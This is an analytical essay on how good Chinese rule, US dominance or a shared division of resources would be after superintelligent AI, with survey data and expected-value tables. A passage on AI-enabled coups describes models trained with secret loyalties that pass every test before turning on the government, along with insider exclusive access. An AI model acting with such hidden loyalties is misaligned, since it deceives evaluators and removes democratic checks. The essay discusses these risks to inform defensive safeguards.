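Althaus responded in February 2026 with results from a survey of 3,082 adults in the US, the UK, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, which he and his co-authors published in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. They asked whether people agreed that hell should be created if it didn't exist, whether they wanted a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever, and whether they would create such a system themselves. They counted someone as a consistent supporter only if that person agreed with one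 of these statements, chose "forever" as the length of the punishment, and said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever.

By this measure, about 16 to 19 percent of Chinese respondents were consistent supporters, depending on the statement, compared with about 10 to 14 percent of Americans. Most Chinese respondents were atheists or agnostics. The figures for Turkey and Saudi Arabia were similar to China's or higher.

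These percentages come from only 1,084 of the respondents. Althaus and his co-authors excluded anyone who failed either of two attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly, gave an impossible age or contradicted themselves, for instance by saying that 80 percent of humanity deserved extremely happy lives and 60 percent deserved eternal agony.

Wei Dai first looked at a table of 2,980 unfiltered responses, in which a quarter of Chinese respondents seemed to think that at least 58 percent of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. He called this so crazy that there had to be another explanation. Althaus showed him the filtered table, where the figure was 10 percent. Wei Dai then argued that if so many Chinese participants had answered carelessly, those who passed the filters were probably less reliable than the Americans too. Clare Harris, the co-author who analysed the data, replied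 that she and her colleagues had designed the measure so that people who clicked at random would rarely meet it, and that the proportion who met it hardly changed without the attention checks.

The survey's wording supports her on random clicking. Someone choosing at random would agree with a given statement three times in seven and pick "forever" once in eleven, so at most 4 percent of such people would qualify. But careless people don't always click at random. "Forever" was the last option, so someone who habitually agreed with everything and chose the last answer would have a good chance of qualifying.

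The researchers also recruited Americans and Britons through one company, Prolific, and everyone else through another, Positly. On Prolific, 39 percent of Americans were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14 percent in an American sample from Positly, which is much closer to the national figure. So the survey may have missed many of the religious Americans Wei Dai had in mind.

The survey gives good reason to doubt that ordinary Chinese people are less drawn to eternal punishment than Americans, but the gap between the two countries is too small and uncertain to count much against China. The survey also did not measure the values of the people who would be in charge. Althaus and his co-authors say that the secular Chinese government lacks the religious fanaticism behind some of the worst future risks, and on that narrower point they agree with Wei Dai.

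### Could the party rule forever?

How bad Chinese rule would be depends on how long it lasts. Caplan argued in a post on Econlib (2005) that "succession is the key to longevity" for totalitarian states. They have often softened after a founder's death, as the Soviet Union did after Stalin and China did after Mao, because the heirs believed less in the ideology or wanted a quieter life. A state could try to keep its future leaders loyal by isolating them from the outside world, but then it would fall behind freer rivals.

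China's part of a shared future might turn out better than a world dominated by the Chinese Communist Party. If there were a free society next door, Chinese leaders and citizens could see another way to live, and the party would have a reason to learn from it. With no rivals, the party could seal itself off without any disadvantage.

ASI could let the party escape the problem, though. A leader who didn't age would need no heir, and a country whose machines did its research would need less contact with foreigners. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) divides the task of making an institution permanent into preserving information, carrying out the founders' intentions and preventing disruption. It lists ageing and death, foreign intervention, and technological or social changes that favour new values among the past causes of disruption to regimes. In China's part of space,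 AI censors might suppress new values, and a treaty that guaranteed China its share would protect against foreign intervention.

According to *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, Americans with AGI could do the equivalent of summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking them what the Constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court. The Chinese equivalent would be a faithful model of Xi that settled every later dispute about what Xi Jinping Thought requires. The party has changed course before by reinterpreting its founders. Deng Xiaoping brought in markets while still honouring Mao, who had died and could not object.

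Once the CCP has ASI and secure territory, the chance that its rule over a share of the future becomes permanent is surely much higher than general estimates of the chance of lasting totalitarianism. On Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5 percent probability that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* put the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 percent, on a highly simplified calculation. Both estimates account for all the ways such a regime might fail to arise, most of which would already be ruled out in this case.

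Policies could still change under permanent party rule. A reader, titotal, objected that Delaney treated the party's present values as fixed, although its leaders' view of the world had changed massively several times in a century. Delaney answered that people with ASI could preserve their values unless they chose to stay open to change. Both could be right, since a leader might lock in the party's monopoly on power and leave everything else to his successors. China's part of the future might then alternate between milder and harsher periods for thousands of years, and nobody could vote the party out during the harsh ones.

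### Reform, succession and surveillance today

China came closest to political reform in the 1980s, and in his interview with Democracy Paradox, Pei described a brief period when genuine reform, even democratisation, seemed possible. The party removed reform's best-known supporters in the leadership, Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang, before the decade ended. According to ChinaFile's *The Anatomy of Collapse*, Deng made no fundamental political concessions to the protesters of 1989 because his farm reforms had revived the economy, and he could reasonably hope to build a powerful modern state without such concessions.

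China's economic reforms are a discouraging precedent for anyone who hopes that abundance will free the country. The party reformed the economy when it needed growth, and growth then made political reform less necessary. ASI would supply far more growth. Pei argues in his book *The Broken China Dream* that the post-Mao reforms have since been reversed on nearly every front under Xi, according to the Hoover Institution's notice for a talk on the book (*The Broken China Dream*, 2026).

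The rules on succession are one example. Deng's generation brought in term limits and expected leaders to retire, so that nobody could rule for life as Mao had. China abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018, and in 2022 Xi began a third term as party leader without promoting an obvious heir. The next party congress is due in 2027.

Xi is 73. If ASI arrives in 2030, he may well still be in power. If a slowdown like Plan A delays it until 2040, he will be 86 or 87, and someone else will probably make the lasting decisions. A successor could be worse, and a struggle to succeed him could itself be dangerous. But people who think Xi is unusually repressive compared with other Chinese leaders since Mao have a reason besides safety to prefer the later date.

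China already has many of the tools for watching its citizens. In Xinjiang, police have used a data platform that combines checkpoint records, phone data and other information to pick out people for investigation. During the pandemic, people needed a green code on a phone app to travel or enter buildings, and in June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou turned some people's codes red to stop them protesting about frozen bank deposits.

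After an outcry, the authorities punished the officials responsible. That November, people in many cities protested against the lockdowns, and within weeks the government dropped most of its restrictions. The police tracked down protesters afterwards, but public anger had probably helped to change a national policy. Surveillance in China still relies on human officials, who make mistakes, and the leadership still worries about unrest. ASI could remove both limits, so the present system is probably milder than the one that would follow.

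### People, culture, party and leader

"China" can mean 1.4 billion people, a civilisation, a party with about 100 million members, or one leader. These have different values, so what China would do with part of the universe depends on which of them ends up in control.

If the ASI obeyed Xi or a successor personally, his character would matter more than anything else about China. One of Delaney's readers found some comfort in experiments in which many people who were given money shared some of it with a stranger, even when they got nothing in return. A ruler who controlled galaxies could make billions of people happy with a tiny fraction of his resources, so even a little kindness would do a lot of good. But the experiments used ordinary volunteers and small sums, and the results may not apply to people who reached the top of the CCP by surviving decades of purges and factional struggle.

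If the party as an institution had control, how it chooses leaders and what its members believe would matter more. Those beliefs may be less rigid than the party's slogans suggest. Althaus and his co-authors guess that only 5 to 25 percent of members are true believers in communism, and they cite a Pew analysis which found that 40 percent believe in feng shui, which is not a Marxist doctrine. Careerists are less likely than zealots to torture people for an idea, but they are also less likely to risk their positions to stop it.

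Chinese people and Chinese culture would have the most influence if lock-in failed or the party chose to loosen its control. A culture can change beyond recognition over thousands of years, and Taiwan shows that Chinese culture can support a free society. Korea also shows how much difference the form of government can make within a single lifetime. North and South Koreans had a common language and history when their country split in the 1940s, but the South is now more than 20 times richer, and the North still runs political prison camps.

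The values of ordinary Chinese people are therefore a good guide to a Chinese future only if that future stays open to change rather than being locked in. Critics of sharing confuse the people with the government when they cite the party's crimes as proof of what the Chinese are like, and supporters do the same when they cite the warmth of their Chinese friends as proof of what Beijing would do.

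### What number to put on it

Suppose a free society that keeps improving its values is worth 1, and that China's part of the future has the same resources. This free society is an ideal, and the US might also fall short of it. As an illustration, suppose China's part has a 15 percent chance of reforming and becoming as good as the ideal, an 80 percent chance of staying comfortable but stagnant under the party, and a 5 percent chance of having rulers who are deliberately cruel on a large scale. The table shows how the average value of China's part depends on the values given to stagnation and cruelty.

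| View | Comfortable stagnation | Large-scale cruelty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort is most of what matters | 0.8 | −1 | 0.74 |
| Comfort and moral progress both matter | 0.4 | −1 | 0.42 |
| Missed moral progress costs nearly everything | 0.1 | −1 | 0.18 |
| Both matter, and cruelty could be extreme | 0.4 | −10 | −0.03 |

All four people in the table agree about what China is likely to do. The first three disagree about how much a comfortable society loses by never learning anything new, and Delaney would probably be closest to the third. The fourth agrees with the second about stagnation but thinks cruelty with ASI could be ten times as bad, which alone makes China's whole share slightly worse than nothing.

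A reasonable person could therefore choose any value from a little below zero to about three-quarters. Higher figures require confidence that China would reform or that freedom hardly matters. Figures far below zero require either a chance of cruelty much higher than 5 percent or the belief that a cruel future could be many times worse than the good futures are good. Both are possible, but the party's repression of its opponents today doesn't establish either, because holding on to power is a different aim from creating suffering for its own sake.

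News from China could change these numbers. Reform would become more likely if the party chose a successor to Xi by an orderly process, or gave control of its most powerful AI to a large body instead of one man. Raising the probability of reform from 15 to 50 percent, and lowering that of stagnation by the same amount, would raise the second person's average from 0.42 to 0.63. It would also be a good sign if Chinese leaders let their AI advisers contradict party doctrine in private, and a bad sign if they trained those advisers to report disloyal colleagues.

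The terms of an agreement could matter even more. If the US got an enforceable ban on torture throughout China's part of space, and the ban made the cruel futures merely stagnant, the fourth person's average would rise from −0.03 to 0.49.

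## How good would US dominance be?

Winning would not automatically turn the United States into the ideal free society worth 1 on that scale. Most people who argue for an American lead in AI focus on how bad a Chinese lead would be and say less about what America would do with ASI. Their hopes depend on American institutions still working afterwards.

### The case for an American lead

The best-known version comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He begins with military power. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while tens of thousands of Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks ASI could produce a century's worth of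 military advances in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive. The country with that lead might even be able to defeat a nuclear power, for instance by using better sensors to find its submarines and tiny drones to disable its missiles.

If someone is going to have that much power, Aschenbrenner wants it to be a democracy. His main reason is uncertainty about values rather than the superiority of American ones. He believes in freedom "because I don't know what the right values are", and he trusts societies that can experiment, argue about the results and change course, whereas a dictator with ASI could enforce one opinion forever.

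This argument should appeal even to people who think American values today are badly mistaken. In 1850 the US held more than three million people in slavery and women could not vote. Abolitionists and suffragists were able to publish, organise and eventually win, although ending slavery also took a civil war.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a narrower case. In its good scenario, the US stops Chinese laboratories from smuggling American chips, renting them abroad and copying American models. By 2028 US models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies use that time to set the rules for AI. In the bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, China deploys them faster than the US deploys its own, and it gains influence over poorer countries by supplying cheap data centres. Anthropic's central premise is that the political system in which the best AI is built will shape how everyone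 uses it, so elected governments should have that responsibility. Anthropic would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, which is a reason to check its argument carefully.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still thinks democracies should be ahead in AI, but he has changed his mind about how fast it should be developed. In January 2026, according to Semafor, he wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies, though carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. That September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on AI companies to slow down because AI was speeding up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

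Amodei's plan would let democracies slow down only by the size of their lead over China, according to a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). If they slowed more, he says, Chinese projects might pull ahead and be able to "militarily dominate democracies". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Amodei now wants the US to use its lead to improve safety, which still requires the US to be ahead.

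None of this is an argument for permanent American rule. Anthropic says the competition has no finish line, and Aschenbrenner hopes that very different values will continue to flourish. Someone could agree with both about the next five years and still prefer a shared future to US dominance.

### What the case takes for granted

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, points out that Amodei expects AI to transform science and work, and perhaps to escape human control, but treats it as an obedient tool of governments like today's when discussing foreign policy. Any argument that American institutions would keep ASI in check has the same problem, because ASI would change those institutions too.

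Elections and courts can constrain a president only if the people whose help the president needs refuse to defy them. After the 2020 election, Donald Trump asked Georgia's chief election official to "find" him enough votes to win, and pressed Vice President Mike Pence to reject some states' results. Both men refused. In 1974, Richard Nixon surrendered his secret tapes when the Supreme Court ordered him to, and resigned after senators from his own party told him they would not save him from removal. If AI systems did the work of officials and soldiers and always obeyed the president, nobody would be in a position to refuse.

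AI could also strengthen the checks on power. A system that put the law above any individual's orders could not be bribed, threatened or worn down. How good US dominance would be therefore depends heavily on whom American AI obeys when a president and a court disagree.

Freedom of speech lets people hear a good argument, but it doesn't make them act on it. Americans can change their moral views, as they did on same-sex marriage, which about a quarter of the public supported in 1996 and about two-thirds support today. But they have heard the arguments against factory farming for half a century and still kill around ten billion land animals for food each year.

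Dominance might also remove competition, which has helped the US to improve. Aschenbrenner lists competition among the ways that societies correct their errors, and a dominant America would have no serious competitor. During the Cold War, segregation embarrassed the US in front of newly independent countries in Africa and Asia. The Justice Department made this point to the Supreme Court in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the case that ended legal segregation in schools, and warned that racial discrimination was helping Communist propaganda. Black Americans and their lawyers were mostly responsible for the change, but the rivalry with the Soviet Union gave the government an extra reason to support it.

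### Who would actually be in charge?

People who say that "America" should lead rarely say which Americans would be in charge. It would most likely be the president. In Plan B, as *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes it, the government merges the staff, computers and algorithms of the main US laboratories into one project that the president ultimately controls. The government already has considerable power over these companies. In June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* expected the government to go further and take over the companies, since it could use the Defense Production Act and many voters would approve.

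If ASI arrives in 2030, the US president will be whoever Americans elect in 2028. That is an advantage over China, where the public will not choose the next leader, but it also means that people who support US dominance now don't know who would be in charge.

A company might hold the power instead, if it built ASI before the government understood what the company had. The public would have no power to remove its chief executive, as shareholders and directors would. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that AI companies could match states in intelligence gathering and cyberweapons without facing any of the democratic checks on states. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial races are dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company is winning this one and objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

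Congress would be safer, because 535 people with opposing interests would find it hard to plot a coup together, but it is slow to act. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to stop Chinese firms from using restricted American chips in foreign data centres, and by mid-May the Senate had not passed the bill. Congress's greatest power is over money. English parliaments gained much of their influence because kings repeatedly ran out of it, but a government that earned its income from machines would depend less on legislators.

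Anthropic and Aschenbrenner both write about an alliance of democracies rather than the US alone. America's allies have leverage now because one Dutch company makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea produce most of those chips. But an America with ASI could probably learn to do without its allies. An alliance would broaden control only if its members got a lasting vote before that happened.

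### How a few people could seize control

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar's 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, *AI-Enabled Coups*, examines how a small group could take over a democracy. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, and the report describes three ways AI could make those people unnecessary.

A president or general could openly replace human staff with AI systems that obey him personally. He might sincerely say that machines are cheaper or that China is doing the same. Once machines made up most of the army, it would carry out an order to arrest the opposition without resistance. He could also make their obedience permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies.

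The loyalty could also be secret. Someone inside an AI company might train a model to serve him while it appeared to serve the law, and military robots running that model could pass every test before turning on the government. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the coup report's comparison of such systems with human spies. Unlike a single spy, a few compromised models could give rise to a whole AI workforce. Davidson and his co-authors think foreign agents or government officials could plant a secret loyalty too, but they consider the leaders of AI projects the most dangerous, particularly if those leaders have already replaced their employees with AI.

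The remaining route is exclusive access. If a few insiders had much better AI than everyone else, they could use it to plan strategy, hack rivals, design weapons and win people over. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of a new model before its release and gradually begin using it for their own purposes.

A takeover might happen gradually and not look like a coup. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) notes that democracies now decline more often because elected leaders expand their powers than because of military coups. A president could put AI into the tax office, then the prosecutors' offices, then the army, giving a plausible reason each time.

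Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI companies make their models refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check those models for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to their best systems. They want governments to set rules for their own use of AI, supervise the companies closely and buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that dividing power among AI systems protects a country only if no single group can block every way of regaining control. Suppose the army uses models from two companies, but both companies' models run in data centres owned by a third. The third company could disable them all. The test is to list every way of regaining control and find the smallest group of people who could block them all.

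The safeguards would be a small burden compared with what is at stake, and companies could adopt several of them now. But they hinder anyone trying to win a race quickly and in secret. Sharing the best models with more institutions gives spies more places to steal them, and Plan B's merged project puts everything in one place. Plan A, by contrast, makes nearly all AI research public, which would make secret loyalties much harder to hide. So a slower, more open route to US dominance would be more likely to leave power with the public.

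### How healthy is American democracy now?

The two best-known measures of democracy both show US democracy declining. One comes from Freedom House, a Washington nonprofit whose analysts score each country on 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties, each worth up to four points. It gave the US 94 out of 100 in 2010 and has scored it in the low eighties in recent years. It still rates the US "free", and gives China 9.

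V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, surveys thousands of experts on individual countries and adjusts for differences in how strictly they rate. Its liberal democracy index combines the fairness of elections, civil liberties, and how well courts and legislatures restrain the executive. In its 2026 report, V-Dem downgraded the US from a liberal democracy to an electoral one. The downgrade means that elections still decide who governs but the limits on the winner have weakened, and those limits are what would matter most if the winner had ASI.

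Both measures depend on judgement. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at more objective signs, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence that democracy had declined worldwide. They suggested that experts might instead have become gloomier. V-Dem's researchers replied that counting election defeats misses the subtler ways leaders weaken their opponents. Many of the experts on the US are academics, who mostly lean left and may judge a Republican president harshly. But Little and Meng studied the world average and did not show that the American decline is imaginary.

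Ordinary democratic decline is often reversible. In 2023, Polish voters removed a government that had spent eight years weakening the courts. If ASI arrived during a bad period, the people in power could prevent another such election. The state of American democracy in the year ASI arrives therefore matters most, and the trend since 2010 gives some reason to worry.

### The other 96 percent

Polls show little enthusiasm among non-Americans for the leaders of either country. In 24 countries that the Pew Research Center surveyed in 2025, a median of 34 percent had confidence in Trump to do the right thing in world affairs, compared with about 25 percent for Xi. But in Gallup's polls from the same year, which covered many more countries, median approval was several points higher for China's leadership than for America's. Pew's sample includes many rich democracies and US allies, which may explain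 part of the difference. Opinions also change with the president, as they did when Barack Obama took office. Preferring Washington to Beijing also doesn't imply consent to permanent US rule.

*AI 2040* describes one way the US might share its wealth. In the scenario, companies pay the American government for permits to run AI chips and robots, and in 2032 the government uses most of the money to pay every American adult $45,000. Adults in other countries get an average of $1,200. According to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, the payments abroad go to around 4 billion people and leave out China, which is having its own AI boom.

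With about 270 million American adults, the payments total roughly $12 trillion at home and $5 trillion abroad, so foreigners get more than a quarter of the money. By 2035, the American payment has grown to about $1 million and the foreign one to about $9,000, less than a hundredth as much. The foreign share of the total has fallen to around 12 percent.

These payments belong to Plan A, in which China is a partner, so they don't forecast how a dominant US would act. They are more useful as evidence of what people who care about foreigners think American voters would accept. Hamamoto reports that the foreign payment was intended as "a concession to political reality" and not as a fair amount. Even that payment may be more than voters would accept, since the US has usually spent about 1 percent of its federal budget on foreign aid, and in 2025 the Trump administration dismantled USAID, the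 main US aid agency.

Whether $1,200 is generous depends on how one values extra money. It is more than the average person in Malawi or Burundi now earns in a year, so a small fraction of America's wealth could end the worst poverty on Earth. This would increase total welfare enormously, but judged by fairness it would still be a poor deal, because foreigners would lose their jobs to the same machines and have no claim on the profits.

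Foreigners would also have no way to protect the payments. Epoch AI observes that rich countries already support many people whose labour has little market value, above all the elderly, and could do so indefinitely. But foreigners, unlike the elderly, cannot vote for that support. Epoch AI also discusses giving people a share of the machines and a switch to turn that share off, which would work rather like a strike. If foreigners had such switches, they could bargain with the US instead of relying on its goodwill. Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* proposes a global dividend system and argues for planning it before AI breaks the link between work and income. The timing matters because other countries have more to offer the US now than they would after it had ASI.

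### What would the US have to do after winning?

*‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, asks what the US would do with its lead if it built AGI a year before China. Chinese leaders would know that AGI was possible and would rush to copy or steal it. The US could hack or bomb Chinese laboratories, sell China the technology, or enjoy a year of rapid growth and watch China catch up. Gwern thinks supporters of the race should say which they would choose and why a real government would go through with it.

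Gwern's main example is the first atomic bomb. The US had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 until the Soviet Union ended it in 1949. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking Moscow first, which might have kept the monopoly, but the US was never going to do it. Gwern also rejects the reply that the AGIs will think of something, because their best ideas may be ones the government has already refused to carry out.

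Aschenbrenner argues that a large enough lead would be overwhelming. The US could then impose safety rules and stop other countries from building ASI, much as it built a system to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In return, it could offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits. But the nuclear system did not preserve American dominance, and eight other countries now have nuclear weapons, including China and North Korea.

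If China were a year behind, growth alone would not make the US dominant in time, so the US could not count on outgrowing its rivals to avoid confronting them. In Scott Alexander's example of two equal economies that grow by 150 and 100 percent a year, the faster one is only 25 percent larger after the first year.

Other supporters of an American lead aim for less than dominance. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from the think tank IFP, argues that a longer lead gives the US more time to manage risks and more leverage over China. IFP also wants the two governments to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance. This plan answers Gwern's question, but only by giving up on dominance, since the lead would end in an agreement. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) adds that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

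Full US dominance would require someone to watch every large data centre in the world, and be ready to destroy any that broke the rules, for as long as the dominance lasted. This would risk war. It would also change the US itself, because a government that spied on and threatened every other country would need a great deal of secrecy and a very powerful executive, both of which would make it less likely to stay open at home. A gentler option, in which the US promises not to interfere in China, would leave over a billion people under the Communist Party. Advocates cannot count the liberation of these people as a benefit of US dominance unless they explain how it would happen.

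### What US dominance might be worth

Suppose the US has a 60 percent chance of staying a free society that keeps improving its values, a 35 percent chance of ending up under a small group that keeps everyone comfortable but stops learning, and a 5 percent chance of ending up under rulers who are cruel on a large scale. A more pessimistic person might lower the first figure to 30 percent and raise the second to 65. These figures are illustrative, like the 15, 80 and 5 percent used for China. The table applies them to the same four moral views, with equal resources in every case.

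| View | China's part | US, 60% chance of staying free | US, 30% chance of staying free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort is most of what matters | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Comfort and moral progress both matter | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Missed moral progress costs nearly everything | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Both matter, and cruelty could be extreme | −0.03 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

The US does better in every row because it is more likely to stay free, but how much better depends on one's moral view. Someone who cares mostly about comfort has little reason to care which country is in charge. For someone who thinks that missing out on moral progress would destroy nearly all of the future's value, American rule is about three times as valuable as Chinese rule on the optimistic figures and less than twice as valuable on the pessimistic ones. Each extra ten percentage points on the chance that America stays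 free adds 0.09 to the value of American rule on this view, but only 0.02 for someone who cares mostly about comfort.

The chance of cruelty is the same for both countries because nobody knows who would lead an American coup. Anyone who thinks Americans would be much less likely to end up with a cruel ruler should raise the last row the most. Someone who objects to ruling people who have no vote should give even a free America less than 1, unless it gave the rest of the world a say.

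Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, seems to have a middling view. Hamamoto reports that he gives Plan C, in which the US spends some of its lead on safety, a 40 percent chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover and a 20 percent chance of a great future. On those numbers, about half of the futures that avoid a takeover still fall well short of great. Some of those may involve Chinese victory or war rather than bad American government, so he probably thinks the US would rule better than the numbers suggest.

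The easiest mistake here is to compare American ideals with Chinese practice. Describing the US by its Constitution and China by its prison camps decides the conclusion in advance. Article 35 of China's constitution also promises freedom of speech, of the press and of assembly, but it is not a reliable guide to life in China. Admirers of Beijing make the opposite mistake when they compare its speeches about equality among nations with America's record in Iraq.

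The US's actual record is still much better than China's, as Freedom House's scores suggest. But both records come from a time when rulers needed other people's cooperation. Anyone who expects ASI to free Xi's successor from that need should expect it to do the same for an American president, and then ask what would still restrain each of them.

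## How value changes with the size of each share

The figures for Chinese and American rule both apply to a future in which one government controls all the resources. In a shared future, each would control only part of them and would have neighbours who might trade with it, threaten it or compete with it to reach other galaxies.

To value a shared future, multiply each party's share of the resources by the value of its rule and add up the results. Then add what the parties gain by trading with one another and subtract what they lose through conflict. As a formula:

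V = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + s₃v₃ + T − C

Here s is a party's share, v is how good the world would be if that party ruled all of it, T is the gain from trade and C is the loss from conflict. As before, a free society that had all the resources and kept improving its values would score 1.

The formula works for dividing territory but not for joint rule, because the decisions two governments make together might be better or worse than the average of what each would have decided alone.

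### Why a split can equal a lottery

On a linear view, the trillionth happy life counts as much as the first. With a fifth of the galaxies, China would therefore do a fifth of the good it would do with all of them. A 20 percent chance that China gets all of them has the same expected value.

The same is true of every party, so a split is worth as much as a lottery whose odds match the shares. If American rule over everything is worth 0.5 and Chinese rule 0.3, then an equal split, ignoring trade and conflict, is worth half of 0.5 plus half of 0.3, which is 0.4. A coin toss for the whole universe has the same expected value, because it gives an even chance of 0.5 or 0.3.

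The odds of winning have to match the shares, though. If the US would win an open race four times in five, racing would be worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.46, which beats the equal split if we ignore the risk of war or a misaligned takeover. A split with no trade also can't beat giving everything to the best ruler, because an average can't exceed the highest number in it. Anyone who holds a linear view and thinks the US would rule best therefore needs another reason to share, such as gains from trade or a safer route to ASI.

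### What a leader would accept

Most things people want for themselves have diminishing value. A first house matters far more than a tenth. A simple model of this is a square root, so that doubling the value takes four times the resources. A guaranteed 20 percent of the resources is then worth about 45 percent as much as all of them, while a 20 percent chance of getting everything is worth only 20 percent as much. Someone with these preferences would give up that chance for a guaranteed 4 percent of the resources.

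A national leader offered either a sure 20 percent of the universe or a 20 percent chance of all of it would probably take the sure share at once. It would give him any comfort he could think of, while losing the gamble might mean prison or death. A utilitarian who thinks value grows in proportion to the share would value the two options equally. The leader's eagerness makes an agreement easier to reach, but it doesn't show that the agreement is morally better than the gamble.

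The timing of this choice matters. The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before AI greatly speeds up research. They list the "veil of ignorance" among the opportunities that close early. While nobody knows who will win, a guaranteed share insures everyone against losing, but a country that has clearly won would be giving away what it already has.

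Even behind the veil, overconfidence could prevent a deal. With square-root preferences, a guaranteed 35 percent of the resources is as good as a 59 percent chance of getting all of them. American leaders who put their chance of winning at 80 percent would hold out for 64 percent of the resources, unless they were also worried about losing control of AI. Chinese leaders would accept 20 percent if they thought their chance of winning was below about 45 percent.

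Some selfish preferences don't have diminishing returns. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by MacAskill and Moorhouse, points out that someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, collect galaxies for their own sake, or want grander monuments than a rival. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* similarly argues that the owner of a thousand galaxies could live roughly a thousand times as long as the owner of one, because they would have roughly a thousand times as much usable energy. A ruler who wanted only to live as long as possible would be indifferent between the sure share and the gamble, and one who cared only about outranking everyone else would gamble.

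### Does abundance make sharing cheap?

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that advanced technology could create so much wealth that fighting over shares would make little sense. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander similarly hopes that Plan A will produce "a massive surplus that can satisfy everyone".

The size of space makes this plausible. Roughly 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a 20 percent share would give China about 4 billion, or nearly three for each of its present citizens. Suppose, for illustration, that all these resources come to a trillion trillion times what humanity uses now, and that each tenfold increase does the same amount of good. Going from today's resources to the full amount would take 24 tenfold increases. A country that got 35 percent would fall short by less than half of one such increase, and would keep 98 percent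 of the gain.

That is a strong argument to put to a government that wants its citizens to be safe and rich. But it doesn't work on a linear view, where losing 65 percent of the galaxies means losing 65 percent of the good they could have held, however many there are. This disagreement matters more as a country gets wealthier. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people who have met their ordinary needs to spend the rest on whatever they never get enough of, which for a ruler might be happy lives or shrines to himself. Wealth alone doesn't seem to make people generous, since MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away about 6 percent of what their fortunes could earn in a year.

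A party might use the first hundredth of its share quite differently from the rest. China could keep all its people comfortable with a tiny part of its galaxies, and the value of the remainder would depend on what its leaders wanted once everyone was comfortable.

### A split of 35, 20 and 45

Hamamoto reports that Plan A in *AI 2040* would give the US 35 percent of the world's computing power and robots, China 20 percent and everyone else 45 percent. That 45 percent would go mainly to nuclear powers and to countries with data centres or chip factories, such as Britain, India, Russia and Taiwan.

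The values used here are 0.5 for American rule, 0.3 for Chinese rule and 0.45 for the rest. They are illustrative and not estimates, but they aren't arbitrary. On the earlier figures, 0.3 is the value of Chinese rule to someone torn between the view that comfort and moral progress both matter and the view that a future without moral progress loses nearly all its value. The same person would put American rule at a little over 0.5 if they were also split evenly between the optimistic and pessimistic forecasts for American democracy. The 0.45 reflects a mixture of stable democracies and harsher governments.

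| Party | Share | Value of its rule | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 0.50 | 0.1750 |
| China | 20% | 0.30 | 0.0600 |
| Others | 45% | 0.45 | 0.2025 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.4375 |

US dominance would be worth 0.5. The relative value of sharing, r, is the value of a shared future divided by the value of US dominance, so here it is 0.4375 ÷ 0.5 = 0.875. If nobody traded or fought, and no misaligned takeover occurred in either case, a shared future would be worth an eighth less than US dominance.

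China's value affects this result less than one might expect. If China's part were worth nothing, r would fall only to about 0.76. Chinese rule would have to be worth about −1.9, nearly four times as bad as American rule is good, for the shared future as a whole to be worthless. Lowering the value of the other countries from 0.45 to 0.3 would reduce r to 0.74, a slightly larger drop than setting China's value to zero. People who argue about sharing rarely discuss how India or Russia would use their galaxies, although the rest of the world gets more than twice as much as China under this split.

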